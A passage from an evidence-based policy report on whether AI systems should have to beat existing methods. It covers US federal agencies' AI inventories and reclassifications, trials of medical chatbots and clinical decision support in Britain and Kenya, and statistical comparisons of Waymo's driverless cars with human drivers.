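Canadian government departments, by contrast, answer a questionnaire that produces a risk score. Higher scores bring stricter requirements, such as those for peer review and human oversight. The head of the department must approve systems at the second-highest risk level, and the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, must approve those at the highest. Friedler and Selbst note that this approval is the only solid barrier to deployment, and that departments can lower their score by promising safeguards. Still, an American official at the lowest appropriate level is less likely to refuse than someone with no stake in the project.

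### What agencies had filed by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place for high-impact systems or stop using those systems. M-24-10 had required much the same practices by December 2024, with extensions of up to a year, but its replacement set the later deadline.

The inventories filed for 2025 suggest that few agencies were ready. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, of which 445 were high-impact. The entries for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The safeguards themselves may still have been in place, and some agencies updated their entries around the deadline.

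FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that VA had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. VA had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every system that fell short, and listed one high-impact system, which removes personal details from documents.

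Other agencies' filings were less complete. NASA said its single high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact system did not yet meet all the requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had published no update at all. Hardly any agency had used a waiver, so waivers don't explain the gaps. The Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that it did not class as high-impact.

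Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. It had completed most of the entries for its more than 50 high-impact systems, but some changes made the record less informative, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled a licence-plate tracking tool as a pilot, although the department had said it became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". The pilot label exempts the tool from the required practices if its use is limited in scale and duration. The update also showed that ICE had been using AI translation in immigration interviews since June 2025, though the earlier inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

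The department also retired ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. ICE had used it since February 2019. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it hadn't helped in the way ICE intended. If she is right, testing it against officers' own judgement, or against a formula using only two facts, like the one that matched COMPAS, might have shown this years earlier.

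Agencies have stopped or withdrawn some systems since the rule came in, but FedScoop describes none that an agency dropped because the old process worked better. The inventories would rarely reveal such a result. FedScoop reports that the questions on high-impact systems include whether the agency has done pre-deployment testing and an independent review, but an agency can answer yes without disclosing how the AI performed compared with the staff. Most descriptions of what a system does are about a sentence long, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*.

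Friedler told FedScoop that VA's 2025 inventory had less detail than VA had provided in 2024 about how it managed risks and protected veterans from inappropriate uses (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). She acknowledged that VA might be taking the same care without publishing it.

### Avoiding the rule by reclassifying

An agency doesn't have to make the comparison if it decides that a system is not high-impact. In 2025, agencies listed 110 systems whose uses OMB presumes to be high-impact but which the agencies had determined were not. Brookings matched more than 1,000 systems across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 had stayed in the riskier category, 32 had moved out of it and eight had moved into it. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement systems at the Justice Department. One of the downgraded systems sorts threats reported to FBI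 field offices.

High-impact systems made up 12.3% of the 2025 total, down from 16.5% for the equivalent categories in 2024. Some of that fall came from a change in what NASA reported. It listed 425 uses in 2025, up from 18, because it had begun to include research projects, and almost none of them were high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14%.

Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Friedler told FedScoop that this is hard to judge when a person makes the decision with the AI's help, and that asking whether the AI is part of the process at all would be much easier. M-24-10 used the same phrase in its definitions, but its reporting rules also covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings. Even then, Just Security criticised Homeland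 Security for applying the label too narrowly.

The government's personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), has since encouraged a narrow reading of the rule. In August 2026 it advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact, although OMB lists hiring and pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies their own justification for the decision. OPM thinks that agencies have been too cautious and that avoiding AI may be making federal hiring slower and worse. The advice leaves M-25-21 in place but means agencies will apply it to fewer systems.

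The argument works if officials review each case independently, but they may not. Early mammography software may have made radiologists less careful, and a manager with 300 applications and an AI summary of each has a strong reason to rely on the summaries. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards.

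Independent checks on these classifications are starting to appear. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, had reported no high-impact systems. In September 2026 its inspector general, an internal watchdog, told it to classify its AI systems better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Such a review can bring a system back under the rule, but the agency would still choose its own evidence for the comparison. In federal hiring, an agency that follows OPM's advice does not have to find out whether its managers choose better employees with the AI than without it.

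## Chatbots that give medical advice

A federal agency can compare an AI system with its staff because it knows which decision the system will inform. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are harder to judge this way because hundreds of millions of people use them for all kinds of tasks, and many ask about their health. In the United States, 43 million patients ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month, according to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025).

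These chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write replies by training on huge amounts of text. The models do very well on medical exams, but people who consult them about symptoms may do no better than people who search the web.

### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on chatbots that give medical advice comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

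The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, choosing a response and listing the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

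The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant using the model named one | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |
| Model alone chose the best response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
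| Participant using the model chose the best response | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group named one in a little under half of cases. They were also more likely to name a dangerous condition that needed ruling out. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and in every group they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

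Choosing the right response matters more than naming the right conditions, because a patient who goes to hospital for the wrong reason still gets seen. On that measure, the chatbots did no clear harm, but they had no advantage over a free and familiar alternative, so all three would have failed a requirement to beat existing methods. Bean and colleagues concluded that none of them was ready for direct patient care.

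### Where the exchange failed

The models lost some of their accuracy because participants didn't tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* suggests that chatbots are worse at this partly because doctors learn much of the skill of taking a history from their supervisors, and nobody writes it down for a model to learn from.

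The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but in at least half of those the participant left it out of the final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended that a participant in Britain call part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

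Better communication could have closed only part of the gap in choosing a response. The models alone chose the best response 56% of the time on average, so participants who exactly followed the advice of a fully informed model would still have been wrong about 44% of the time.

Medical training doesn't remove the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model barely improved doctors' diagnoses. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

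#### Cheaper tests did not predict the result

Companies usually test medical chatbots with exam questions, and sometimes with conversations in which a second model plays the patient. Bean and colleagues tried both methods. For the first, they scored the models on 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

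Simulated patients chose the best response 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard, and for naming conditions they were unrelated to the human scores. A regulator who relied on either kind of test would have approved chatbots that did not measurably help their users.

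### Newer models

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and companies have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what such systems can do. They expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit. Better questions from the chatbot and one clear recommendation might fix many of the problems seen in 2024.

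Nobody appears to have published a similar trial of the public using a newer general-purpose chatbot. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot built for one medical purpose, which is closer to the products that NICE appraises. A September 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care. The symptom studies mostly recorded what people said they would do, not whether they followed the advice or sought care.

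#### Microsoft's simulated cases

The most impressive recent results come from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 and announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several language models. It starts with limited information about a patient, asks for more, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers arrive. This is much closer to a doctor's work than answering an exam question is.

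EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A cheaper version scored 81% on the hard cases, at less than half the estimated testing cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

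These are large differences, and the emergency cases show that the system's advantage isn't limited to rare diseases. But the cases were simulated, so the study couldn't measure whether the diagnoses would help patients. The simulation also supplied the findings that the system asked for. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, which is how the chatbots in the Oxford trial lost much of their accuracy.

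Microsoft also compared its system with weaker care than some patients would get. It tested the system against individual physicians, whom Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’AI di Microsoft supera i medici nei test. Quanto manca alla corsia?* (2026) describes as generalists. A hospital would normally send a patient with a baffling illness to specialists, who might discuss the case as a team. But a generalist is the right comparison for a patient who can't reach a specialist.

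Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but hasn't given a start date. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. The study should show whether the system can gather the information it needs from real patients. Because the study resembles shadow running, it won't show whether patients do better with the system. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Google is testing its own system, AMIE, in real medical visits.

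Researchers at the same Boston hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model, o1, on records of 76 emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). These were real patients, but hospital staff had already examined them and written up the findings. When the study came out in April 2026, o1 was more than a year old, which one scientist called "ancient history" in machine learning, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

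### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. In 2025 Penda tested AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checks an officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it detects no problem and yellow for a moderate concern, which the officer can choose whether to read. A red warning blocks the screen until the officer acknowledges it.

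*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the notes for errors. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that officers without it made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, so there was a lot to improve. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI.

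In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference may be small because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer does. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. AI Consult warns officers about missing information, and the physicians judged errors from the notes, so an officer who did the same things but wrote more down would appear to make fewer mistakes. Errors in taking the patient's history fell the most, by 32%.

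#### The randomised trial

An independent evaluation needed an outcome that didn't depend on the notes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by an expert panel. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls this one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

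Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted ones favour AI. This may be because the researchers randomised officers, and the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at clinics like that one, the raw comparison makes AI look worse than it is. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each clinic's estimate was very uncertain.

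The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite.

In a sample of 1,000 red warnings, the panel rated 92% as fully or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. As in Oxford, users ignored much of the good advice. Penda had tried to prevent this by making the tool run automatically. Officers had to open an earlier version themselves, and they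 used it in only about 60% of visits.

A trial like this can also miss rare benefits. A clinical officer named Njeri told reporters that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed (Michigan Public, 2026). She thinks she would otherwise have sent the child home. One such case has little effect on a count of treatment failures over two weeks, even if it matters more than all the others. But a single case can't show how often the tool helps or misleads officers.

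#### Whether AI Consult would pass

AI Consult wouldn't yet meet a rule that requires proof of better patient outcomes, but it might meet a non-inferiority rule. The upper end of the interval, 8% higher odds of failure, is well inside the 20% margin that the Swedish mammography trial used. However, Agweyu and colleagues didn't set a margin in advance, and they warn that their trial can't show the tool is equally safe when it comes to rare harms.

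The model's low cost makes a strict rule look unattractive here. Running it cost about $0.04 per patient, or $40 for every 1,000. If it really prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs about $8, not counting software, training and staff time. Antibiotic spending was also lower in the AI group by about $0.15 per patient, which is more than the model cost to run. A clinic could reasonably adopt a tool this cheap on uncertain evidence, provided it kept checking for harm.

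Neither study tested whether Penda could have matched the AI's results by adding more decision trees to a simpler tool, its reminders for clinicians. Penda introduced these reminders, based on fixed decision trees, for some common conditions in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, adherence to guidelines at its clinics rose from the national baseline of 40% to more than 90%, according to Korom and colleagues. Penda made other improvements at the same time, so the rise can't be attributed to the reminders alone, and they covered far fewer situations than AI Consult does.

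### Applying the requirement to a general-purpose chatbot

Penda could run a trial because it had a defined tool, a group of staff and a record of what happened to patients. The makers of general-purpose chatbots have none of these for the medical questions users ask. A rule requiring evidence before deployment would also come too late, since the public already has access. In practice, a regulator has to decide whether chatbots should keep answering such questions, and in what form.

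The right comparison for a medical chatbot is what people would do if it declined to answer. Many would search the web or guess, as the Oxford control group did. On that evidence, people in Britain would have lost little in 2024 if chatbots had refused to discuss symptoms. The evidence doesn't cover other medical uses, such as explaining a diagnosis or preparing for an appointment, and it may no longer hold for symptoms.

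#### When the alternative is no care

Supporters of medical chatbots often point to people who can't see a doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in wealthy countries, according to Agweyu and colleagues. Someone with no clinic nearby can benefit from advice that is much worse than a doctor's.

This is a good argument against comparing chatbots only with doctors, but not against comparing them at all. The Oxford control group had no doctor to consult either, and still did at least as well as the chatbot users. The trial can't show how a chatbot would help someone who has to treat the illness without professional help, because participants only had to decide when and where to seek care. A trial for people without access to care would need different questions, and would ideally take place where they live.

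Poor access is only part of the problem. Agweyu and colleagues note that in poorer countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. For those patients, a tool that improves care at the clinic may do more good than one that replaces the visit.

A good trial should also compare the chatbot with a structured symptom checker, which asks set questions and so depends less on the user knowing which symptoms to mention. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* reports that one such tool gave the right level of urgency for 91% of written cases based on real triage errors. In earlier studies that the paper cites, laypeople managed 47% to 62%. These figures are a reason to include a symptom checker in the trial, but they don't establish how well it would do, because the cases differed between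 studies and a tool's score on written cases can overstate what its users achieve.

At least one company could easily test a medical chatbot against an older method. Infermedica's free website, Symptomate, offers both a structured questionnaire and a newer conversational version built on a language model. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* describes 116,890 completed sessions over 28 weeks in 2025. Users chose which version to use, so any difference in what they planned to do next may reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Infermedica could have compared the two fairly, at little extra cost, by assigning visitors at random.

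#### Models that change faster than trials report

Both main trials tested models that were out of date when the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues call their trial a "temporal benchmark" for this reason. NICE's advisers suggest tying approval of hospital AI to one version, but this would be hard to do for a chatbot whose maker updates it every few months.

The testing was quick. The Oxford team collected all its data in eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. The journal accepted the paper a year later. In Kenya, enrolment took 12 weeks, and the paper was accepted more than ten months after enrolment ended. A company with its scenarios and analysis plan ready could repeat the Oxford design for every major release and publish the results within weeks. Its main difficulty would be keeping the scenarios secret so that developers couldn't tune a model to them.

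A repeated test of this kind would measure decisions about invented patients. Measuring users' actual health would take longer, but a company with millions of medical users is better placed than Penda to recruit 100,000 people. It could ask for volunteers, randomly assign them different versions of the chatbot, and track their health afterwards. Choosing what to measure is harder. Agweyu and colleagues consider it an open question which outcome suits a general-purpose tool, since a measure specific to one disease misses most of what the tool does. This is already a problem in a clinic, and a chatbot's users are more varied than a clinic's patients.

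### Chatbot or medical device

American and European law both define a medical device mainly by the purpose its maker intends. A program sold for detecting cancer on X-rays is a device and needs a licence. A general assistant usually falls outside the definition, even if users upload their X-rays and ask about cancer. The 2016 exemption for decision-support software covers advice to health professionals, so a company that sells a chatbot for diagnosing patients directly can't rely on it. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI deals with products that count as medical devices, so the standards under discussion wouldn't automatically apply to a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same advice as a licensed product.

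In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature meant partly to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The paper points out that mistakes can reach patients with no clinician to catch them. Advice that understates the danger can delay life-saving treatment, while advice that overstates it mostly leads to unnecessary appointments. A trial of such a feature should count these two kinds of mistake separately.

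Whatever its legal status, a feature like this has a stated purpose, so a regulator could require its maker to show that people choose the right level of care more often with it than with a web search. But if the requirement applied only to products with a stated medical purpose, companies would have a reason not to state one. OpenAI could withdraw the feature and leave people to ask the ordinary chatbot the same questions, much as US agencies can avoid their own rule by reclassifying a system. The requirement would be harder to avoid if it depended on how many people use a chatbot for medical advice rather than on how its maker describes it.

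## Driverless cars and the cost of waiting for proof

A driverless car is easier to compare with existing methods than a chatbot is, because the alternative is a human driver and researchers can count crashes per mile for both. But fatal crashes are rare. Americans drove about 92 million miles for every road death in 2013, so a company can test a car for years without finding out whether it would kill fewer people than human drivers do.

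### How many miles it takes

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far a company would have to drive its driverless cars to show whether they were safer than human drivers. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Consider a car that has never killed anyone. If it were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, with a chance F of a death in each mile, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn). Once that chance falls to 5%, the company can say with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, because a worse car would have been even less likely to get that far. Solving for n gives:

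n = ln(20) ÷ F = 3.00 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, a car with one death on its record would need to drive about 435 million miles, and a car with two would need to drive about 580 million.

Showing that a car is better takes far longer if the improvement is small. Suppose a car causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. In a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths and the car about nine, but luck could easily move either figure by three. In 11 billion miles, the figures would be about 124 and 99, and luck would typically move them by only about ten. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this is roughly the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles.

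Injuries and crashes are much more common, so the distances are shorter.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with a spotless record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the car is 20% safer | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Researchers therefore count injuries and airbag deployments instead of deaths. An airbag deploys only in a fairly hard crash, and its deployment is easier to verify than an injury such as neck pain. A car that has fewer such crashes will probably cause fewer deaths, but this is an inference, like the one from fewer interval cancers to fewer deaths from breast cancer.

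Kalra and Paddock's calculation also ignores what a company knows about its car before testing it on public roads. A safety researcher in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the road miles add to that earlier evidence. For example, suppose track tests make it 80% likely that a car has half the human death rate and 20% likely that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it has the lower rate rises to 95%. But this result depends on the initial 80%, which usually comes from the company's own tests. The same researcher warns that people still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

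### The argument against waiting

In 2017 Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, projected road deaths under each policy in 500 scenarios, which differed in how the cars were introduced, how people adopted them and how the cars improved, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

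The 10% policy could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Across the scenarios, waiting led to a similar number of long-run deaths at best and more than half a million additional deaths at worst. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars a case of "the perfect being the enemy of the good".

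The slightly safer cars themselves save few of those lives. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. If cars that were 10% safer had done a tenth of the driving, they would have prevented about 350 of those deaths. Cars that were 90% safer and did half of the driving would have prevented nearly 16,000. An early start therefore saves many lives mainly by making very safe cars common sooner. On these invented figures, getting there one year sooner saves as many lives as the slightly safer cars would save in 45 years, and a one-year delay would cancel those savings.

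#### Whether early use speeds improvement

One assumption in the RAND model is that cars improve faster once they are in use. This is plausible because a large fleet encounters rare situations more often. But a company can also learn without selling rides to the public, by using simulations and cars with a trained driver ready to take over.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, offers a partial test of whether wider use rapidly makes driverless cars safer. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd had put the Google project's rate 64% below. The studies used different data, and Waymo has since removed the safety drivers and moved into cities that are harder to drive in, so the similar figures may hide real progress, but they aren't evidence of rapid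 improvement from wider use.

#### Whether a bad start turns people away

The 10% policy could backfire if early crashes turned the public against the technology. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues say these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

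They did not stop the industry. Waymo's driverless mileage grew from about 74,000 miles in 2020 to 39 million in 2024. But Waymo's cars were much more than 10% safer than human drivers, so we can learn little from its growth about how people would react to cars that were only 10% safer. If such cars had done a tenth of American driving in 2015, they would have been in crashes that killed nearly nine people a day. That would have been fewer deaths than with human drivers, but it is hard to imagine the public ignoring them.

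#### Whether anyone could verify a 10% improvement

A regulator following the 10% policy would also need to know when a car had become 10% safer than human drivers. Confirming a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. The regulator would have to rely on injury data, simulations and track tests instead, and might approve a car that was somewhat worse than human drivers. The RAND comparison assumes that the cars really are 10% better when they are introduced.

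Very unsafe cars are easier to identify. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. A regulator could reject such a system without exposing anyone to it. The result also means that one company's good safety record shouldn't count in favour of another's product.

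### Waymo's record

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes involving | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
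| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

Some of these counts are back-calculated from Waymo's percentages. The intervals are calculated from the counts. They allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the estimate for human drivers, which are probably the larger source of uncertainty.

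Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods that its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals and data that others can download. It started with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

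The comparison counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones. The federal road-safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate by nearly half to compensate. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo made no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so its figures may understate its advantage on those measures.

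#### The insurers' study

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, dealt with unreported crashes differently. They read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They decided that 22% were, or might have been, serious enough to report.

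Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. Crashes with a known injury were 81% less common. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often, although the second difference could be due to chance.

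Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the two analyses agree closely on how often human drivers have injury crashes in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure is more than three times as high as the IIHS one, probably because the IIHS researchers used an average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars operate. If the IIHS figure were right, Waymo would still be much safer than human drivers there, but its reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 90% to about 64%.

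### Objections to the comparison

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that the IIHS researchers counted were empty, so they had fewer people in them who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much this matters for driverless cars from all companies. Among fairly severe crashes, 28% of those with a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang left out empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap.

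Jang's adjustment, applied roughly to Waymo's newest figures, would lower the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 72%. It would not affect the reduction in airbag deployments, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. An empty car that injures nobody still benefits the public, unless empty trips add enough traffic to cause extra crashes.

The operators also write the crash descriptions that outside researchers depend on. Jang used a language model to read them and found that its output tended to follow the operator's account. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only seven. People may read the descriptions more sceptically. The IIHS team also had data on injuries and airbags, but it still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

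Insurers want more evidence before they charge less to cover automated driving. Their trade association says they need credible data on how often claims occur, what they cost and what causes them (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Every car in a fleet may share a software fault, whereas one person's bad habit affects only one car. Regulators therefore still need to look for defects in a fleet that beats human drivers overall.

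#### Deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Its total is just short of 275 million miles, but even that distance would show a death rate no higher than the national one only if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes.

The IIHS data allow a rough estimate for Waymo's areas. Human drivers there were in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national one partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately, but it counts only three crashes with a serious injury or a death. At most three were therefore fatal, unless Waymo failed to obtain the police report for another.

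Luck could easily explain three instead of six, but it would less easily explain none or one. Six is probably too high an estimate, though, because people are less likely to die in slow crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

If Waymo really cuts deaths by 80%, it has a good chance of proving this against the national rate after about 580 million miles. It now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could reach that total by the end of 2027. The fleet of 100 test cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined would have needed about 26 years to drive as far. But Waymo can drive this much only because cities already let it carry passengers, so no company could have supplied the same proof before deployment.

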